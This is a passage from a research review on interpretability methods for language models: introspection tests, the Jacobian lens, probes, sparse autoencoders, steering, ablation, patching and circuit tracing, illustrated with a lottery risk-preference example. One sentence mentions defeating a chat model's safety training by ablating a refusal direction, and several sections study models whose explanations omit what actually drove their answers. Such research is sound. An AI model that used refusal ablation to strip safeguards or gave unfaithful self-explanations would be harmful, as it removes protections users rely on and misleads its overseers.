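Lindsey tested grounding by changing the model's internal state. He recorded Claude's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for bread. He then added this vector to the model's activations in another conversation, where he had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

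At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the thought correctly. A model that had already mentioned the word could infer the injection from its own text. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The models also described how the thought felt, but Lindsey could not verify those details with this experiment and warns that they may be embellishment.

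Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable responses at its best layer, but named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it was. Even the detection is doubtful in places, because at one setting that they considered good, injected vectors also led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

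In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they left the model's activations alone and used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often reported these manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. They still failed to tell the two apart when the researchers offered "a manipulated prompt" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, which might do better. They argue that a general sensitivity to oddity would explain these results, but they don't claim that models lack introspection.

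An injected concept is also quite unlike an ordinary preference, because it appears as an anomaly in the middle of a conversation. A success rate of one in five under the best settings is too low for a measuring instrument.

### Which states a model can put into words

A model might also use information that it has no means of reporting. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for finding the internal states that a model can put into words. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer would affect the network's last layer, at the same position *t* and at every later position *t*′. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

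*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*,

where *h* is the activation vector at a layer and position. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by *J* and convert the result into a score for every token, as the network does after its last layer. The top tokens are those that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many contexts separates this general tendency from the effect in one particular prompt.

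In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote the word. When they swapped the lens vector for Soccer with the one for Rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then split ordinary concept vectors, made much like Lindsey's, into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The expressible part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The expressible part should do somewhat better because the lens is built from effects on the model's words, but the size of the gap suggests that models can report only a small part of what they represent.

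Information outside that part can still guide behaviour. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, it used the correct tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear once they asked when the events took place, because the question had put the label into a form the model could report. So a researcher who asks a model about risk may activate a representation of risk that played no part in the model's choice.

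In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a rule such as "take any prize of at least 125". In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar projection to each token of a chain of thought and train a classifier on the results to detect unfaithful reasoning.

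### A stricter standard for explanations

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposed a standard for deciding whether a model's later explanation of an answer draws on what caused that answer. The test case added a cue to each of 2,116 questions, "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The cue made three small open-weight models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose X. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

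There are two possible reasons why a model's explanation leaves out the cue. The computation that writes the explanation may never use the cue, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. Only tests inside the network can show which is true, and Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual tests are too easy to pass. Each test therefore needs a control that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes the identity of the variable under study.

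| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cue | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same kind from the same layers |
| Copying activations from the decision into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
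| A direction in the activations identifies the cue, and editing along it changes the explanation | The fitting procedure gives a disruptive direction whatever the labels | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

In the last row's test, *E* is the effect of the cue's direction and *E*₀ is the effect of the control. To pass, *E* must differ reliably from zero. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for |*E*₀|/|*E*| must be below 0.5, so that the control reproduces less than half of the effect. *E*₀ must also stay within 0.10 of zero, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for the causal claim. Researchers must also check that the two edits changed the activations by similar amounts.

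None of the three models passed. Copying activations from the decision moved one model's explanation by almost the same amount whether they came from a run with the same cue (0.194 on the test's scale) or a different one (0.189). In Llama-3.2-3B, the activations identified the cue almost perfectly, but erasing the cue's direction had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue, and a scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that small effect. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edit along the cue's direction was about 3 to 12 times as large as the control edits.

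Eftekharizadeh reads a failure as "not established", which seems right because the direction tests edited only one direction at one position and could have missed the route by which the cue reached the explanation. All four models are also small by current standards.

### Testing "because I dislike risk"

The lottery researcher doesn't yet know what caused the choice, so the first step is to check whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. The researcher can offer a choice between 50 tokens for certain and a 25% chance of 200, worth 50 on average, then a choice between 50 for certain and a 90% chance of 60, worth 54. The curved-utility model turns down the first lottery and accepts the second. The cut-off model accepts the first because 200 is above its threshold and turns down the second because 60 is below it, so its explanation is false if it cites a dislike of risk.

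If the choices do fit, the researcher can look for activations that track how risky a lottery is. Changing those activations should change the choice. When the answer is held fixed at the safe amount, it should also change how likely the model is to give risk as its reason. Both effects should be clearly larger than those of an equally large edit along a direction fitted to scrambled risk labels. A 50% chance of 100 and a 25% chance of 200 are worth the same on average and differ in risk, but they also differ in prize and probability, so the researcher needs many lotteries in which risk, prize and probability vary separately.

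If all of this succeeds, a model's statement that it chose an option "because I dislike risk" is evidence that a representation of risk contributed to both the choice and the explanation. It wouldn't show that the model dislikes anything the way a person does.

Without these tests, the sentence is a hypothesis about the pathway. Researchers can use it to choose which lotteries to offer next, or as data in a study of how models explain themselves. A chain of thought is better evidence of the pathway when editing a step changes the answer in the way the edited step implies, though this still doesn't show that the text describes the whole pathway.

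Numerical reports are the most promising, because researchers can fine-tune a model to give attributes known weights in its decisions, then measure how accurately it reports those weights. The measured accuracy applies to the fine-tuned model and to similar decisions. Even when reported and real weights correlate at 0.75, knowing the reported weight reduces the uncertainty about the real one, measured as a standard deviation, by only about a third (√(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66). Reports this accurate could help a researcher see which attributes tend to matter across many decisions, but they are too rough to establish why a model made a particular decision.

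## Finding and changing the representations behind a decision

With an open-weight model, a researcher can look for a representation of risk in the activations, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's choice changes, instead of asking the model whether it dislikes risk. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, using the lottery from the earlier example and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The model switched from the safe 50 tokens to the lottery at about 125.

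### Reading a property with a probe

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. To train one for the lottery, Fan and colleagues ran the prompt many times with different prizes and labelled each run by the model's own choice, risky or safe. They recorded the activation vector *h* at the last token of the prompt and fitted a logistic regression to the labels:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*, with P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

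Fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from memorising individual runs. Fan and colleagues fitted probes at many layers and chose layer 48 of 80, where the probe did best on held-back runs. It correctly classified 82% of held-back trials from their preference games.

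The activations at layer 48 contain information that predicts the choice, but that information may not be an attitude to risk. The lottery prompts differed only in the prize. The random seed affects only how the software samples the answer, so two runs with the same prize have the same activations at the end of the prompt. The probe may have learned only to tell large prizes from small ones, and the cut-off model also has to represent the prize. A probe for risk needs to be trained on lotteries in which risk and prize vary separately.

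### Listing active features with a sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only the property that the researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features without any labels. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, used one that Google DeepMind had trained for its open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The model's activation vector *r* has 3,584 numbers. The network has to represent far more concepts than that, so it spreads each concept over many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. The SAE turns *r* into a list *z* of 131,072 features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

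*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*r* + *b*ₑ), and *r̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d.

The function *f* sets weak features to zero. To train the SAE, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and collect the vectors at one layer. They then adjust the SAE's weights to minimise the average of

loss = ‖*r* − *r̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of nonzero features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The formula has no term for whether a feature matches a human concept or affects the model's answer.

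The features come without names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking another language model what those passages have in common. Chen and colleagues instead chose 46 economic topics first, had a GPT model write example phrases for each, and looked for features that responded strongly to one topic and little to the rest. They found 7,278 such features, 5.6% of the total. With either method, the name is a hypothesis about when the feature becomes active.

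Fan and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features from the company Goodfire to see which features were active during the lottery task. The top feature was labelled as being about decisions that involve comparing probabilities, and the second as being about picking one of the options on offer. They take this as support for the theory that probability-based reasoning drives the choice. This conclusion is too strong, because the labels describe the prompt. A model that ignored the probabilities and applied a fixed cut-off would have read the same prompt and could well activate the same features. Some active features also had no obvious bearing on the task, such as "The Russian word for brick", which was among the strongest when the model listed uses for a brick.

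Chen and colleagues get closer to the decision by estimating how much each feature affects the answer. They had Gemma read newspaper articles and predict whether each would raise or lower some economic quantity. For a feature with activation *z* at a given token, its contribution is

*c* = *z* × ∂ℓ/∂*z*, summed over the tokens of the article,

where ℓ is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "increase" and "decrease". A feature scores highly only if it is active and a small change in it would shift the prediction. For business investment, corporate-finance features made up 61% of the total contribution. For the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, the largest share (31%) came from features about financial markets.

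They also asked Gemma to weight the same 46 topics by importance. For four of the fourteen quantities, including the bond rate, its weights had no statistically significant correlation with the measured contributions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the self-reports are unreliable, which fits the earlier evidence on models' explanations. But the comparison can't show whether the self-reports or the measured contributions are wrong, because the contributions depend on the topic labels and are accurate only for small changes.

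### Adding a direction

Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. The researcher picks a direction *v* and adds some multiple of it to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. The direction can be the probe's weight vector *w*, the column of *W*_d for one SAE feature, or the difference between two averages. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from a difference between averages. They gave the model 50 moral dilemmas, each with five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. They kept the pairs of answers that another model rated as clearly different, then subtracted the average activations of the selfish answers from those of the altruistic ones.

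If the answer changes, the researcher has shown that altering the activations in this way at this layer causes the output to change. A probe alone can't establish causation. However, the experiment doesn't show what the model does without the intervention.

### Steering against prompting

Fan and colleagues compared steering to increasingly sophisticated prompts. The simplest gave the model a persona, such as someone who "slightly likes to take risks". Others included chain-of-thought instructions, six worked examples, or both. In the lottery, they varied how many of the six examples showed the risky choice. They ran 40 simulated agents per condition.

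| Intervention in the lottery | Prize at which the model switched |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Persona, "barely risky" | no change |
| Persona, "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
| Two risk-related SAE features, moderate strength | gradually, from about 75 |
| The same features, stronger | 65 to 70 |
| Probe direction | anywhere from about 30 to 200, as chosen |
| None (second setup) | about 100 |
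| Six examples with reasoning, from none to all of them risky (second setup) | 97 to 101 |
| Chain of thought (second setup) | about 140 |

Using the probe, the researchers searched for the strength that would put the switch at a chosen prize, and missed by about 2 tokens on average. No prompt gave them this control. Personas had either no effect or an extreme one, and the switch did not move even when all six examples were risky.

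Fan and colleagues ran the worked examples and the chain of thought on a different copy of the model, at higher numerical precision and with free-text answers. The table shows that, without any intervention, this copy switched at about 100, where the two options have equal expected value, so it no longer demanded a premium for risk. They call the switch at 125 "human-like risk aversion", but it seems specific to one way of running the model.

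Some of the steered choices are also too extreme to count as risk-seeking. A model that switches at 30 gives up a guaranteed 50 for a 50% chance of 30, so it ends up worse off even if it wins. No positive exponent in the curved-utility model produces this choice, because 50^*a* is larger than 30^*a* for every positive *a*. The direction may make the prize look bigger to the model, which would be expected if the probe learned to recognise large prizes, or it may push the model towards the words "Risky Option". The SAE results don't have this problem, because switches between 65 and 75 correspond to exponents of roughly 2.6 to 1.7, which are strongly risk-seeking but coherent.

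The second preference task was the ultimatum game. Another player has 100 tokens and offers the model some of them, and if the model refuses, neither gets anything. Without steering, the model accepted offers above about 30 tokens. An altruistic persona lowered this threshold to 10, and the probe could set it between 30 and 60. In this task, prompting with examples also worked well. As the share of acceptances among the examples rose from 0% to 100%, the threshold fell steadily from about 40 to 10.

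Fan and colleagues treated acceptance as a sign of altruism and labelled the probe's training data accordingly. But a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, because refusing leaves it with nothing. The direction they found could represent altruism, self-interest or a general readiness to say yes, and we can't tell which from the threshold.

In the creativity tasks, the model listed uses for a brick and improvements to a stapler. Five other language models scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing the condition. Boosting three SAE features for creativity changed the average score by −0.23 points for the brick and +0.45 for the stapler. Asking for a chain of thought raised the brick score by 1.52 points, and adding a creative persona to a chain of thought raised the stapler score by 0.59, so good prompting beat SAE steering on both tasks. Probe steering looks better,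 with brick scores rising from about 4.0 to 8.2 as the target went from 3 to 9. But GPT-5 was the only judge and had also labelled the probe's training data, so the probe's direction may partly capture GPT-5's preferences in creative answers.

### Investments and gifts

Chen and colleagues make a stronger case for SAE steering because they also tested choices that should not change. They asked Gemma to choose between a fund that tracks the US stock market and US government bonds. To make it more cautious, they either told it how risk-averse to be ("10%", "20%" or higher) or strengthened a single SAE feature. Both methods moved it towards the bonds. Strengthening the feature shifted its choices smoothly, while the instructions caused sudden jumps, as they also did in GPT-5.5.

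The smoothness is partly a product of the design. Chen and colleagues chose steering strengths intended to change the model's probability of choosing the bonds by an equal amount at each step. They had no such calibration for an instruction to be 20% more risk-averse. The comparison does show that SAE steering can be calibrated in this way, which is useful for experiments.

They then offered Gemma two projects with identical risk, one with a net present value of $12 million and the other of $7 million, so an investor's attitude to risk should not affect the choice. Under SAE steering, Gemma chose the $12 million project at every strength, but sufficiently strong instructions to be risk-averse made it choose the $7 million one. When asked what happens to bond prices as interest rates rise, Gemma also answered correctly under SAE steering, but prompting again made it answer incorrectly. The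 instructions had changed much besides risk aversion inside the model. In the original investment choice, the largest unintended change in an economic topic was about half as large as the change in risk aversion.

These results are evidence against the explanation that steering simply made Gemma favour the answer "2". That would account for the shift towards government bonds, which were option 2, but it would also have shifted Gemma towards the worse project, which was option 2 as well. The results don't show that the feature represents risk aversion in an investor's sense. Its public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", is broader.

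Steering with Sun and Zhang's altruism direction also changed Qwen's actual choices. In the dictator game, Qwen gave away $15 of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The human average lies between those amounts, so some intermediate strength would presumably match it. That match would not be evidence that Qwen and people decide alike, because the researcher would have chosen the strength to produce it. When used to simulate people, steering is a way to fit a model to data, and its accuracy still has to be checked on new questions.

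Pushing the other way did not make Qwen reliably selfish. Giving fell slightly as the strength was lowered to −2, but at more negative strengths the amounts in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. At large strengths in either direction, the answers became less coherent, and Qwen occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

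Steering also sometimes affected Qwen's wording and its choices differently. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, raising the altruism strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but increased the payment by only 50%. When Qwen decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had previously betrayed it, steering along a forgiveness direction made its language more forgiving but its transfers smaller. Its answers described rebuilding confidence with a cautious transfer of about $30, so a researcher who scored only the text would have reported success.

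### A direction that works need not be the one the model uses

It is tempting to conclude that if a risk direction moves the choice, the model normally decides by means of that direction. The cut-off model shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the log-odds with which it picks the lottery are

*L*(*n*) = (*n* − 125) / 10.

The model switches where *L* is zero, at 125, whatever the safe amount. Suppose steering only adds a constant to the log-odds. A constant of 5 moves the switch to 75, and a constant of 6 moves it to 65. These results are close to what Fan and colleagues got from their SAE features, even though this model has no attitude to risk.

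A direction with this effect is easy to find. A network scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of its last vector with a fixed vector for that answer, *u*_A for the safe amount and *u*_B for the lottery. Ignoring a rescaling step just before the scoring, adding α(*u*_B − *u*_A) to the last vector raises the lottery's score relative to the safe amount's by α‖*u*_B − *u*_A‖². This works in any such network, however it reached its decision, and adding a vector at an earlier layer can have the same effect.

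Changing the safe amount while steering would help show whether steering has raised the exponent of a curved utility or added a constant to a cut-off rule. If the switch is at 75 when the safe amount is 50, a raised exponent should put it at 30 when the safe amount is 20 and at 150 when the safe amount is 100. With an added constant, the switch stays at 75 for all three safe amounts.

Fan and colleagues' risk features may have played little part in the model's choice without steering. The feature the researchers boosted became the most active one under steering, but it had not been among the top features before. This isn't conclusive, because a weakly active feature can still have a large effect.

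The direct test is ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding to it. With *v* scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*,

so that nothing in the activations points along *v* any more. If the model relies on this direction to take account of risk, its choices should now respond less to risk. Ablation has worked well for at least one behaviour. Fan and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who could reliably defeat a chat model's safety training by removing a single direction associated with refusing requests. A null result is harder to read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that other features may carry the same concept and take over.

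Neither Fan and colleagues nor Sun and Zhang report an ablation, or any steering along unrelated directions for comparison. That comparison matters because a strong enough push in any of many directions might disturb a close choice. The usual comparison is a random direction of the same length, but this is a lenient test. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, so a random push has almost no component along whatever direction the network is using. Pushing along another meaningful direction, or one fitted to scrambled labels, as in Eftekharizadeh's tests of explanations, is more informative.

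Sun and Zhang do make one such comparison. They made a separate direction for expecting altruism from others and asked Qwen to predict what the other player would give. The new direction changed the predictions more than the direction for Qwen's own altruism did. This is some evidence that each direction has a specific effect, though the two overlap.

A dose-response curve plots the choice against the steering strength. A smooth curve rules out a sudden breakdown of the model as the explanation, but it can't identify the mechanism, because adding a constant to the log-odds also produces a smooth curve. The curve is most useful when it departs from the expected pattern, as it did when strong negative steering made Qwen more generous.

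Correcting a model's mistake by steering has the same weakness. Gemma wrongly predicted that interest rates on short-term government debt would rise during the 2008 financial crisis. When Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature associated with quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds by central banks, Gemma predicted a fall and mentioned central banks cutting rates. The researchers describe this as correcting an omission in the model's reasoning. That may be right, but a reminder about central banks could improve the forecast whatever had caused the original error.

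These studies can therefore support the claim that researchers can change particular choices a model makes in a controlled way, sometimes while leaving others intact. To claim that a representation of risk helps produce the model's ordinary choices, researchers also need to show that ablating that representation changes those choices much more than ablating comparison directions does.

### How far to trust the features

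SAE results also depend on the assumption that the features are real parts of the model's computation and not just a convenient way to describe it. The evidence is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights and got features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained networks. A random network still carries information about which words are in the prompt, so a feature that responds to "lottery" can appear without any decision process behind it.

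Steering partly answers this objection. When Chen and colleagues strengthened the features for a topic and asked Gemma for any three economic concepts, the model named ones that matched the topic, such as "option" and "call" for derivatives. A network with random weights could not do that. The result supports the link between a feature and its label, but it is not evidence that the feature plays a role in any particular decision.

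The list of features also depends on how researchers build the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) found that larger SAEs contain some features that capture information missing from smaller ones. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random seed often leaves fewer than half of the features the same. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never activate. The model may therefore follow the rule "take any prize of at least 125" even if a search finds no feature for it.

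Features can also fail to activate when they should. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. A researcher who relied on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the S. A feature for risk could likewise fail to activate when a more specific feature, such as one for gambling, is active.

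Simple methods often work as well as more complex ones, or better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2 models. Prompting steered the models better than any method that worked on the activations, and a difference between two averages detected concepts better than SAEs did. Fan and colleagues' creativity results also support this. Barez and colleagues consider probes and other supervised methods more direct when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and see SAEs mainly as tools for discovering which concepts are present.

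Chen and colleagues found an exception when they used Gemma's activations on company news to predict share prices. The trading strategy based on their labelled SAE features had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's ordinary activations. Prompting's advantage also does not matter for validation, because a prompt that changes a choice more effectively than steering does may still reveal nothing about how the model makes that choice.

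Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different seed, and broad groups of related features are more consistent than single ones. Chen and colleagues' topic scores, which combine many features, should therefore be less sensitive to the seed than their steering experiment, which relies on one. Repeating the analysis with SAEs trained from different seeds would show whether a result depends on the seed, but it would require training the additional SAEs.

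A more ambitious remedy changes the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who fine-tune the model together with its SAE and force the feature directions to be at right angles to each other. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the features, and researchers can recover those features reliably. This is progress toward building models that are easier to study, but it helps less in explaining why Llama switched at 125, because the fine-tuned network is a different model and may not decide in the same way.

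## Tracing a decision through the network by intervention

Steering can show that changing activations at layer 48 changes the model's choice, but not how the model got from the prompt to that choice. To trace this, researchers change one part of the network at a time during a run and record the effect on the answer. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, take the logic of this method from the philosophy of science, where X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

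### Removing a part, or replacing it

The simplest such intervention is ablation, applied here to a whole component, usually an attention head, rather than to a direction. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own way of selecting which tokens to draw information from.

Setting a head's output to zero is the crudest way to ablate it. The head may never produce zero in normal use, so later layers can malfunction for reasons unrelated to the decision. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. If every reference lottery offers a safe amount of 50 tokens, the average still contains that amount, so the ablation can't show whether the model uses it.

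Activation patching is more precise. It needs two matched prompts that differ only in the thing under study. Suppose both prompts offer a 50% chance of 100 tokens, but the safe amount is 20 in one and 50 in the other. The curved-utility model takes the lottery in the first case (it switches at 50) and the safe amount in the second (it switches at 125). Researchers call the first prompt "clean" and the second "corrupted", though there is nothing wrong with either. They run the clean prompt and store its activations, then run the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by the stored one. The normalised patch effect is

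effect = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Researchers often measure the output as the log-odds of one answer over the other. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the lottery are 2.0 on the clean prompt and −1.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 3.5. These and the other numbers in the table are invented.

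| Activation copied from the clean run | Log-odds of the lottery | Patch effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0 |
| Safe amount's token, before the first layer | 2.0 | 1 |
| Safe amount's token, after layer 20 | −0.8 | 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2 |
| Last token, after layer 20 | 1.3 | 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 |
| Last token, after the final layer | 2.0 | 1 |

The second and last rows would be 1 in any transformer, because the prompts differ only in that one token and the answer comes only from that last vector. The middle rows show that by layer 20, most of the influence of the safe amount has moved from its own token to the position where the model answers, so some attention head in the first 20 layers must have carried it. Patching heads one by one would show which.

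With the cut-off model, both prompts give the same answer, so the denominator is zero and there is no effect to trace. The method also can't distinguish the curved utility from a rule such as "take the lottery if the prize is at least two and a half times the safe amount", because both must combine the two amounts. Patching supports claims about where a piece of information affects the answer, but claims about what the network computes from it need further tests.

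The result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean one. If two heads both carry the safe amount and either alone is enough, the first experiment gives a large effect for each head and the second gives none for either.

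### From single effects to a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

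The researchers worked backwards from the answer with a variant called path patching. A head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do. Path patching replaces the head's output only along a chosen route, so they could measure each influence separately. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the clue of a repeated name.

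Three heads in the late layers push the output directly towards the right name. Wang and colleagues called them name movers, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. To test the copying, they applied each head's weights to the vector for a name and checked which tokens the result would promote. The name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Working backwards, they found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, mostly by passing on its position, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that push against the right answer.

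Wang and colleagues then set three criteria for the circuit. Let *F* be the average log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, *M* the whole model, and *C* the circuit. They ran the circuit with every other head mean-ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit 3.10, or 87% as much.
- **Completeness:** for every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. The circuit and the model should suffer alike from the same damage.
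- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some subset *K* whose removal leaves a circuit in which *v* makes a large difference.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than usual because it compares only how well the circuit and the model perform. A circuit could match the model's score while computing the answer differently. A simpler circuit that left out two of the groups came closer to the model's score than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it did worse on completeness.

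The full circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original score. The completeness results were mixed. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, the circuit's and the model's scores fell together. When they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire original score. Most of these subsets made no sense in terms of the proposed algorithm. The circuit also covers only attention. The researchers left the feed-forward layers in place throughout, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first.

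Better support came from testing a prediction that if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could easily have failed if their account of the mechanism were wrong.

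All these figures come from comparing only two names. On that measure, GPT-2 Small is right 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model and task, presumably because the model's most probable next word is sometimes neither name. The circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name at all. Similarly, a circuit for the log-odds of A over B in the lottery would leave out whatever makes the model answer with a letter.

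### Attribution graphs

Finding the circuit took many separate experiments on one type of sentence. Attribution graphs are meant to map the pathway for a single prompt more or less automatically, using features instead of heads. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, which describes graphs for an 18-layer language model.

The first step is to build a replacement model. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers using a sparse set of features. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activations it reads, a transcoder predicts the output of a computation from its input. "Cross-layer" means a feature read at one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

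Because the transcoder's predictions are never perfect, the method adds an error term at every layer and position for each prompt, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the predicted one. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original model's answer on that prompt. The method also keeps the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original run. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's input is the sum of the influences on it plus constant terms. The graph's nodes are features, tokens, error terms and possible answers, and its edges are these direct influences.

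Even a short prompt produces a graph too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They estimate how much each node and edge contributes to the answer along all paths, and remove those that contribute least. The pruned graph might show features for the two amounts feeding into a feature for "large prize", which raises the log-odds of choosing the lottery.

The graph can still miss two parts of the pathway. Error terms have no interpretation, so if they contribute 0.9 to log-odds of 2.0, nearly half of the decision is unexplained. The attention patterns are also fixed, so the graph can show that information about the safe amount reached the last token, but not why a head attended to the safe amount. For GPT-2's name task, this would leave out the most interesting step, because the choice of name depends on where the name movers attend.

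Since the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to check it against the original model. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program for making these graphs, lets them set a feature to any value and see how the original model's output changes. If the graph shows a "large prize" feature driving the choice, suppressing that feature should lower the log-odds of choosing the lottery and weaken the features the graph places between it and the answer. The second prediction is the stricter test, because many kinds of damage to the model would lower the log-odds.

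The developers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the case studies they published were successes. That figure is their own judgment, not a test score, but it means that a researcher with one lottery prompt will most likely get a graph that does not explain the choice. Reporting only the prompts with readable graphs also biases a study toward decisions that are easy to trace.

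Anthropic released the program, which two of its research fellows wrote, and applied it to two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. So the method works outside the company that invented it. But Anthropic took part in these replications, so they aren't fully independent, and reproducing a graph doesn't show that it is right. A stronger test would be to plant a known decision procedure in a model, as Plunkett and colleagues planted preferences, and have people who don't know the procedure try to recover it from the graphs.

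### When other components take over

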